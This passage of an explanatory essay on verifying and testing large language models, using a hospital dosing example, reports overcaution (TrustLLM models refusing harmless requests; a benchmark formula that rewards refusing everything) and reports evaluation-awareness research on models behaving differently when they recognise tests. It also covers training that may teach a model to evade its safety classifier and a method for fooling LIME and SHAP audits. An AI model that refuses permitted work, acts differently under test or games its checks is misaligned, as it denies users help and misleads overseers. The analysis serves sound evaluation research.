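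The proof also covers only the prompt that BEAVER examined. Running 32 prompts at once, BEAVER took less than five seconds per prompt on average, so the hospital could check its restricted set of 2,000 questions in under three hours, but not all $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a larger collection of prompts by treating the 300 prompts as a random sample of it, so their claim about the larger collection is statistical rather than proved.

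A smaller problem is that BEAVER assumes the model's probabilities are fixed, but in practice they vary slightly from run to run. Two runs with identical settings disagreed on between three and six of the 300 prompts. A prompt whose bound lies just above 0.9 may therefore receive a certificate in one run and not in another.

### Proving only that a violation is possible

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but looks specifically for harmful replies. The method first compares the average activity inside the model for examples of harmful and harmless replies. The difference gives a direction associated with harm, and the search favours branches that point that way. The result is sound even if the direction is a poor guide, because the method adds up only the true probabilities of harmful replies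 it has found.

The sum is a lower bound on the chance of harm. With 1,000 generated tokens per experiment, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, while the guided search usually found some. The largest lower bound was about one in 750,000, and the smallest positive one was below one in $10^{33}$. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from such examples that the model cannot be certified as safe.

Whether a lower bound on the probability of harm refutes a safety claim depends on the specification. Unless the software drops unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token a positive probability, so every possible reply can occur, including the worst. Any such model therefore breaks a rule that demands a zero chance of harm, and no search is needed to show it. A rule that allows one harmful reply in a million is more useful, and a lower bound of one in 750,000 shows that a model breaks it. A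 lower bound of one in $10^{33}$ refutes almost nothing, because nobody will ever see that reply unless somebody finds a prompt that makes it more likely.

The method never gives an upper bound on harm, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. They report that BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky, while their own implementation of the method certified 20 with a similar budget.

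### Checking a trimmed version of the model

Engineers often verify network protocols and hardware by model checking, in which a program explores a system's possible states to see whether a property holds. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, September 2025) applies this technique to language models. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token with the probability the model gives it. PCTL is a logic for stating properties of these processes, such as "the text will eventually mention a man" or "the text stays readable at every step". The second kind of property is useful because it covers the reply as it is generated, not just the finished text.

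To limit the number of states, their tool keeps only the most probable tokens at each step. It stops adding tokens when their total probability reaches a set threshold, such as 0.8, or when it has a set number of them, such as 15. It groups the remaining tokens into a single "rest" state, which it does not explore further.

The tool computes exact probabilities for this trimmed process. In one test it examined the five tokens that Mistral-7B might write after "The player won because". The probability that the text would lean towards male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms. Building and checking the first of these models took more than 13 hours. The longest continuation in any of the tests was ten tokens, and the largest language models had about 7 billion parameters.

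For the real model, 0.0365 is only a lower bound, because the discarded outputs may also contain male terms. If the tool keeps 0.8 of the probability at each of five steps, it retains $0.8^5$, or about a third. BEAVER also discards tokens, but it reports how much they could change the result. Gross and colleagues checked the effect of trimming in a two-token example with Gemma-2B. Keeping nine tokens per step instead of up to 32,000 changed the answer from 0.005 to 0.004 and cut the time to build the model from 637 seconds to 29. The loss was small, but the example had only two steps.

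Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with near-synonyms such as "athlete", "champ" and "contestant", and the probability of male-leaning text varied considerably. A result proved for one wording of a question may therefore not hold for another, and the same caution applies to BEAVER's certificates.

### Replacing the model with an automaton

A proof about many prompts at once needs some structure that those prompts share. Agarwal and colleagues looked for such structure in October 2026 by turning a very simple language model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one token at a time. Each move between states has a number. The automaton scores a text by multiplying the numbers along each possible route through the states and adding the results. Computer scientists have known for decades how to compare, combine and analyse such machines,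 so a good translation would make these methods available for language models.

The translation starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token $i$ has a vector $v_i$ that carries its information and a score $s_i$ that measures its relevance to the current token. Attention computes a weighted average:

$$h = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

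A program can compute this average without storing all the earlier tokens. It keeps the average and total weight so far, and updates both whenever it reads a token. If two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20, the average is 17.5. A third token with weight 4 and value 5 changes it to (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 5) / 8, or 11.25. Agarwal and colleagues use this method to rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a memory from one token to the next.

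The next step is to approximate the recurrent network with an automaton. This uses a large table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the network's output for that beginning and ending joined together. If the rows follow a small number of patterns, standard linear algebra turns those patterns into the automaton's states. The automaton matches the network for every text up to a chosen length, exactly or with a bounded error.

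This comes closer to a claim about every input than any certificate for a single prompt, but it requires too much computation to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length limit of two, there are about $10^{10}$ beginnings and as many endings, so the table has about $10^{20}$ cells. Filling it requires running the network on every text the guarantee covers. Checking those texts individually, without building the automaton, would take less computation.

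The theorem also covers much less than a modern language model, which has dozens of layers with further calculations between them. Agarwal and colleagues have not applied the method to a real transformer, and they regard the exponential amount of computation as the main obstacle. They suggest looking for ways to estimate the automaton from a small part of the table. Such estimates might work if real models follow few patterns, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

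### The specification behind the proof

BEAVER's certificates are only as meaningful as the oracle that checks the model's replies. To detect leaked email addresses, the oracle reliably searches each reply for 3,294 known ones, but a reply that reveals a person's home address would pass. For code, it looks for 64 patterns associated with insecure programming. No program can decide in every case whether another program is secure, so any such list must miss some flaws or flag some harmless code.

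The toxicity oracle is Detoxify, a neural network trained to score text from 0 to 1. A reply counts as toxic if it or any prefix of it scores at least 0.5. In an earlier set of tests, Wadhwa and colleagues verified Llama-3.1-8B on the same 318 prompts at different thresholds. BEAVER certified 243 prompts as risky at a threshold of 0.4 and 201 at 0.8. All the certificates were valid, so the verdict on 42 prompts depended on the choice of threshold.

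Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red teams rely on the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle undermines every kind of evaluation. This is a fair defence of BEAVER in comparison with ordinary testing, because a bound on the oracle's output is better than an estimate. But it also means the claim that a model rarely writes toxic text still depends on tests of the oracle.

Suppose BEAVER proves that at least 99% of the dosing model's replies to a question will pass a classifier. Pharmacists check a sample of other replies that passed and find 2% of them dangerous. If that error rate applied here, the guaranteed share of acceptable replies would fall from 99% to about 97% (0.99 × 0.98). But the classifier may do worse on this question than on the replies the pharmacists checked. If it fails to flag "two tablets every hour", for example, it could pass every reply to this question,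 including dangerous ones.

Nazeri and colleagues suggest training the model further on the harmful replies they find, but this could make the oracle less trustworthy. Training that rewards a model for passing a classifier may teach it to avoid dangerous text, or to write dangerous text that the classifier does not recognise, and the certificate would improve in both cases.

Verifying the classifier wouldn't solve the problem either. Proving that Detoxify recognises toxic text requires a formal definition of toxicity, and developers use a classifier because they have no such definition. The prospects are somewhat better for dosing, because the harm is a physical event and doesn't depend on how a text reads. One could try to specify what must not happen to the patient and work out which replies would cause it.

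### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to verify the safety of AI systems in general. Jeannette Wing and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, are among its authors. The proposal has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result should be a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

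Suppose the dosing model recommends 1 gram of some drug every six hours, and the specification says that a patient must never have more than 2 grams in the body. The world model could be very simple. Between doses the body removes some of the drug, and a fraction $r$ remains. Just after a dose, the amount in the body is then at most

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is at most 0.3 for every patient the model is meant to cover, the amount provably never exceeds about 1.43 grams in any of them, however many doses they take. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model arrived at its recommendation, so nobody has to analyse billions of weights. As with Fok and Weld's maze, checking a proposed answer can be much easier than checking the system that proposed it.

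Suppose a patient with a damaged liver has an $r$ of 0.6. After four doses the amount is about 2.18 grams, which is above the limit. The proof is still valid, but its world model does not describe this patient.

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, centres on the argument that a proof about the physical world is really a proof about symbols and rules that stand for it. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of such rules. Even with one, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular patient's liver, which are often impossible to obtain. Dickson therefore thinks people should be extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against the most serious dangers of AI.

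Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and helps maintain the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, criticised the approach in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. His criticism comes from software engineering, where people have long used formal proofs, which depend on assumptions that may fail in use. A 2017 study by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions about the parts around the verified code, such as the operating system and the network.

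That study supports both sides. The proofs did not prevent serious failures, including crashed servers and wrong results. But the researchers found no errors in the protocols the proofs covered, and they knew where to look because they knew where the assumptions lay. A proof can therefore make testing more efficient, even if it cannot replace testing.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of Dickson's objection. A world model doesn't have to be complete, and its level of detail should depend on the specification and on how people will use the system. Where possible, it should overestimate the effects that matter. The hospital could assume that $r$ may be as high as 0.5 even if nearly all patients are below 0.3, and the amount would still never exceed 2 grams. The proposal also allows several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so that a guarantee can account for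 uncertainty about which model is right.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, answered both critics in January 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that any guarantee is relative to a world model and defends the approach as useful where people can build good enough models. This is a reasonable reply for dosing, power grids or aircraft, since engineers in these fields already rely on imperfect models with safety margins. But a wide margin can also rule out safe choices. If the hospital allowed for an $r$ of 0.6, the verifier would reject the 1-gram dose for everyone, including the many patients who could safely take it.

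The reply works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. A user may ask for a recipe, legal advice or help with a grieving friend, and the harm an answer can do depends on what the user believes and does next. No world model predicts that with known error, so a verifier could not soundly prove an answer safe. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for the uses that distinguish large language models from earlier software. For narrower uses, a developer could let the language model propose answers and accept only those that a separate verifier can prove safe, provided somebody has checked the world model against real patients.

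## How much reliability can testing and benchmarks show?

Most of what people know about the reliability of large language models comes from tests, and researchers have turned many of the trustworthy AI programme's requirements into test scores. A short calculation can show what a good score implies about the next billion replies, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for language models.

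### Trustworthiness as a set of scores

HELM, an early evaluation project by Percy Liang and colleagues, compared 30 models on seven metrics, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, according to *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024). *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) focused on trustworthiness, which it divided into eight perspectives. It tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with small open models such as Meta's Llama 2. The table gives two models' scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

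| Perspective | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue a text without abuse | 41 | 80 |
| Stereotypes | Disagree with stereotyped statements about groups of people | 77 | 98 |
| Adversarial robustness | Classify sentences that an attacker has altered | 64 | 51 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Handle Shakespearean English or questions about recent events | 88 | 76 |
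| Misleading examples | Answer correctly after seeing examples with false patterns | 78 | 56 |
| Privacy | Withhold email addresses and other personal details | 66 | 97 |
| Machine ethics | Judge whether an action, such as hitting a dog, is wrong | 77 | 41 |
| Fairness | Make similar predictions for different demographic groups | 64 | 100 |

Each score combines several experiments, which can hide large differences between them. For toxicity, an automatic classifier rated the models' continuations of 4,800 texts, and the score is 100 × (1 − the average of the worst ratings). The models wrote some continuations under a harmless system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and others under one designed to provoke abuse. GPT-4 averaged about 76 with the harmless prompt and 6.5 with the hostile one. The 41 in the table is the average of these two results and doesn't describe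 how GPT-4 behaves under either prompt.

Some of the formulas also reward unhelpful behaviour. One test asks about events after the models' training, such as which former pope was buried in a particular week of January 2023. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

$$r + (1 - r)\,a$$

A model that refuses every question, such as a dosing model that always replies "ask the pharmacist", therefore gets a perfect 1. The fairness score has a similar weakness. It depends on how much predictions differ between groups, so a model that predicts the same thing for everybody scores 100, however often it is wrong. Four of the small models scored exactly 100, possibly for this reason.

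A plain average of the eight scores would put Llama 2 ahead of GPT-4, by 75 to 69. But a hospital that cared mainly about unfamiliar questions would still prefer GPT-4, so a single trustworthiness score depends heavily on how much weight each of the eight gets.

*TrustLLM* (2024) was broader, covering 16 models and over 30 datasets. It set out eight principles and tested six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It did not score transparency or accountability. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety principle as requiring that a model's output not harm a user in any way. This requirement applies to every reply, whereas the benchmark reports an average over a sample. *TrustLLM* also found that some models refused harmless requests because they misclassified them as harmful.

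Later benchmarks have kept much of this design. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) assesses models on the same six dimensions, and *TrustLDM* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion language models, which do not have to write text one token at a time. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots in time. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in both, so the scores are not a guide to the models a hospital could buy today.

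### Three thousand clean replies

Suppose the hospital puts 3,000 questions to its dosing model, and pharmacists find no dangerous reply. If each reply is dangerous with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ safe replies in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

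If the model gives no dangerous replies to 3,000 questions, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of that result. But the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million dangerous replies in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the hospital would need about three billion replies with no dangerous ones among them.

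The target of one dangerous reply in 10,000 is more manageable. Showing that a model meets it takes about 30,000 test replies, none of them dangerous. A model ten times better than the target, with one dangerous reply in 100,000, still has about a 26% chance of failing this test. A test that allows one dangerous reply needs about 47,000 questions to support the same claim.

### Lessons from aircraft software

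Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

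Repairing faults as they appear is a slow way to reach very high reliability, because the faults that remain rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of repair. They extended the trend to the reliability an aircraft needs and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

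Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and the program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

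$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If we count questions instead of hours, the hospital's 3,000 clean replies imply a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, and only a 10% chance that the next 27,000 will be.

An observer who already has good grounds for confidence can conclude more from the same tests. In conventional engineering, such grounds include a simple design and small changes to a product that has worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini thought these grounds were usually weaker for software. These grounds are probably weaker still for a language model, which is complex and which its developer may replace with a newly trained one within months.

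Not every use needs the reliability of an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgical robots, which could reduce risk even if only moderately dependable, because human surgeons make mistakes too. If nurses and doctors now get more than one dose in 10,000 dangerously wrong, a model that meets the hospital's target could be an improvement. A popular chatbot may need a stricter target, because it gives so many replies that even a very low failure rate can harm many people.

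In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, they wrote, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the grading. Language models fit this description well. A large developer could perhaps afford to generate three billion replies, but if a pharmacist needs one minute to grade each, grading them all would occupy 25,000 pharmacists for a year. This argument is about cost and doesn't depend on the more radical view that no finite evidence could justify relying on such a model.

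### When 3,000 trials are worth fewer

The limit of $3/n$ applies to real use only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Benchmark questions are rarely a sample of actual use. If the hospital tests only routine questions, the 3,000 clean replies provide almost no evidence about unusual patients.

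The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the hospital writes its 3,000 questions by rewording 60 questions 50 times each. If the model gets either all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the hospital has effectively run only 60 trials, and the limit is about 5% instead of 0.1%. BEAVER's certificates for single prompts don't remove this problem.

The model must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Strictly, the hospital has to start counting again whenever the supplier updates the model. Changing the system prompt can matter just as much, since GPT-4 had toxicity scores of 76 and 6.5 under different system prompts.

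Grading errors also weaken the evidence. If the graders miss 40% of dangerous replies at random, the 3,000 trials count as only 1,800, and the limit rises to 0.17%. If they always miss one kind of danger, such as an overdose expressed in tablets, no number of trials can set a limit on how often it occurs. Large tests often use another language model as the grader, which makes such blind spots more likely. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that grading models favour models that share their training data or design. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) warns that a grader may reward the surface features of expert writing, so that the test measures how expert a reply sounds.

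### Questions that leak into training

Language models are trained on text from the web, and benchmark writers draw on it too, so test questions often end up in the training data. They also get there through blog posts and teaching materials. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that filters that remove copied passages can miss paraphrases. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

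Estimates of the leakage vary widely. *MMBench-Live* (2026) reports that the developers of Llama 2 found contamination in over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ahuja and colleagues that found contamination as high as 91.8% on popular benchmarks. Both figures are for older models, and different ways of measuring probably account for part of the gap. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. It also describes an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models guessed correctly, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the questions.

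The effect depends on how many questions leaked. Suppose a correct answer to a leaked question provides no evidence. If 16% of the hospital's questions had leaked, 2,520 of the 3,000 error-free trials would still count, and the limit would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%. If 91.8% had leaked, 246 would count, and the limit would be 1.2%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, so a few hard questions provide much of the useful evidence in an old benchmark.

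A hospital can largely avoid the problem by writing its own questions and keeping them private. Avoiding it is harder for developers of public benchmarks. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, even restricted benchmarks may reach new models indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. A language model could similarly learn in training to detect tests and behave differently during them, without anyone intending it. Its test results would then accurately describe its behavior during tests but not in ordinary use.

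*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can often recognise an evaluation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, built a tool that measures how well each model recognises tests and how recognisable each benchmark is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of six models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a model was reading a test prompt or an ordinary one. For every model, the classifier had an AUROC above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

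The result shows that the models' internal activity carries information about whether a prompt is a test. The classifier may partly reflect superficial differences in format, and the result doesn't show that the information changes the models' replies. But the possibility that it does has already affected at least one evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

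Suppose the dosing model recognises 70% of the test questions as test questions and answers those more carefully than it would on the ward. Only the other 900 clean replies are then evidence about the ward, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.33%. If the model recognises every test question, the test provides no limit. The best remedy is probably to grade a random sample of replies from real use, because those are the replies the hospital cares about. However, any dangerous reply in the sample will already have reached a nurse.

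### Safety scores that track general ability

Even a fresh test that no model recognises may measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering exam questions, mathematics and common sense, to compute a single capability score for each model. This score was the weighted combination of benchmark results that varied most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them.

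They then compared how the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
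| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a grading model rates highly | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On the sycophancy and weapons benchmarks, more capable models did worse.

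The formula used to score calibration can determine whether a benchmark mostly tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that always reports 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8², or 0.10. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. The first model gets the better score despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

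A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises the work, objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if neither caused the other. Choosing different models could also change the correlations. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are neither intrinsic nor causal and may not persist, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will remain as models improve. This position seems fair. The correlations are good evidence against treating a rising safety score as proof of better safety work, though they are only weak evidence about models with different training.

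The overlap matters less to the hospital than to someone tracking progress in safety research. A more capable model probably makes fewer dosing errors, and a test of dosing accuracy is no less useful because it also tracks capability. But people go wrong when they take a high truthfulness score as evidence of honesty. A model can identify a misconception as false and still repeat it to agree with a user, and this behaviour was worse in the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample.

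### What a good test can establish

A test is most conclusive when the model fails. Wang and colleagues got GPT models to reveal email addresses from their training data, which disproves the claim that the models never do so, even if the prompts were unusual. Red teams work on the same principle, so they do not need a representative sample. But their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure, because red teams look for failures on purpose.

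Comparing two models also takes far fewer questions than proving that either is very reliable. Suppose the hospital gives both models the same 2,000 questions. Model A alone gives a dangerous reply to 30 of them, and model B alone does so on 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests. The hospital can reasonably choose B for questions like these, although B may still be too dangerous to use. *MMBench-Live* notes that leaked questions raise the scores of larger models more, so leaks can distort even a comparison.

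Engineers usually establish a machine's safe operating range, such as the clock speeds at which a chip makes no errors. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, points out that researchers have not managed to define such a range for language models. It considers an error rate measured through extensive testing more realistic than a guarantee of truthful replies. The hospital could measure such a rate for its own wards by freezing the model and its instructions, drawing 30,000 questions at random from the ones its nurses ask, and having pharmacists grade the replies. Grading would take 500 hours at a minute per reply. If no reply is dangerous and the grading is sound, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that at most about one reply in 10,000 is dangerous. The claim no longer holds if the supplier replaces the model or patients' relatives start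 typing the questions.

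## Do feature attributions describe what the model computes?

Testing the dosing model on 30,000 questions can show how often it is wrong, but not which parts of a question its answers depend on. If the hospital knew that the model based the dose on the drug and the patient's kidney function and ignored the nurse's spelling, it would have some reason to expect good answers to untested questions. Feature attributions are meant to provide this knowledge by scoring how much each part of the input influenced the output. They are faithful if the scores match how the model computed the output.

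### Gradients, surrogates and fair shares

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

$$E_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

The two-unit network computes the distance between its inputs. When the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, its gradient is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, because raising the first increases the distance and raising the second reduces it. For a photograph, software makes a saliency map by colouring each pixel according to the size of its gradient.

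A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a model's output equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the real input, then multiplying by the difference between the two. The baseline represents the absence of any features, as a black image does. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest. The average is ½, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

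LIME runs the model $f$ on many altered copies of one input, for instance with words deleted, and fits a linear formula $g$ to the outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write its goal as choosing the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(x')$ is larger for copies close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated formulas. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Researchers call $g$ a local surrogate because it approximates the model near this one input.

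Shapley values come from Lloyd Shapley's work on how the players in a cooperative game should share their winnings. The features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

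The score for feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. According to *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores from each game. SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, estimates these scores by filling in the features not yet revealed with values from other examples.

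### Two models with the same explanation

The axioms make Shapley values seem authoritative, so it helps to calculate some for a hypothetical model. The model uses only two facts about a patient to decide how many grams to subtract from the usual 4-gram limit for paracetamol.

| Kidney disease | Over 75 | Model A subtracts | Model B subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.5 |
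| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −1 |

Model A is the logical function AND, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Model B subtracts half a gram if only one of the facts is true of the patient. If neither is true, it adds a gram and recommends 5 grams, which is over the limit.

Take the patient with both, at input (1,1), and assume that the four kinds of patient are equally common. Model A's average output is 0.25. Among patients with kidney disease it is 0.5, and for this patient it is 1. Learning about the kidneys therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second:

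$$\varphi_{\text{kidney}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.375$$

Age gets 0.375 too, by symmetry. Model B also has an average output of 0.25, but its average among patients with kidney disease is 0.75:

$$\varphi_{\text{kidney}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) = 0.375$$

The two models have identical explanations for this patient but give different outputs for every other patient. The scores also don't predict how a model's output changes when a single fact changes. For a patient of the same age with healthy kidneys, Model A subtracts 1 gram less and Model B subtracts half a gram less, but neither amount matches the score of 0.375.

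The calculation is correct, but two scores can't hold as much information as four outputs. Each patient's scores and the average output add up to the model's answer, so calculating the scores for all four patients would distinguish Model B from Model A. But it would be easier to list the four answers. LIME, with equal weights, would also distinguish these two models, giving each fact 0.5 for A and 1 for B. However, it would give A's scores to a third model that subtracts half a gram for either or both facts and adds half a gram for neither. So we can't use an attribution for one input to verify how the model behaves on others.

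### Saliency maps that outlive the model

An attribution could still describe one output fairly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether popular saliency maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers, and redrew the maps after each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that showed what the trained network had learned should change.

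Plain gradient maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, the ranking of signed scores lost all resemblance to the original almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after many more blocks had been randomized. The method multiplies the gradient by the image (minus a baseline), so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise.

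In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of their training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network could not recognise new digits. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A viewer who judges a map by whether it outlines the bird is judging plausibility, and an edge detector's output would also pass that test.

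*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when a picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. In a picture of one bird on a plain background, a map has little to highlight except the bird. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. The checks are still useful, though, and have become routine. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, proposes several new methods and reports that one of them, SplitLRP, draws almost identical maps when the last three layers of the network no longer have their trained weights.

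### A biased classifier that looked fair

Slack and colleagues asked what a dishonest supplier could do. Suppose a company wants to sell a biased classifier, and a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. Both tools run the model on altered inputs, and these often look unlike real data. The company can therefore train a detector to recognise them and build a combined classifier:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

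Here $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ a harmless one. Volkswagen's engine software worked on the same principle.

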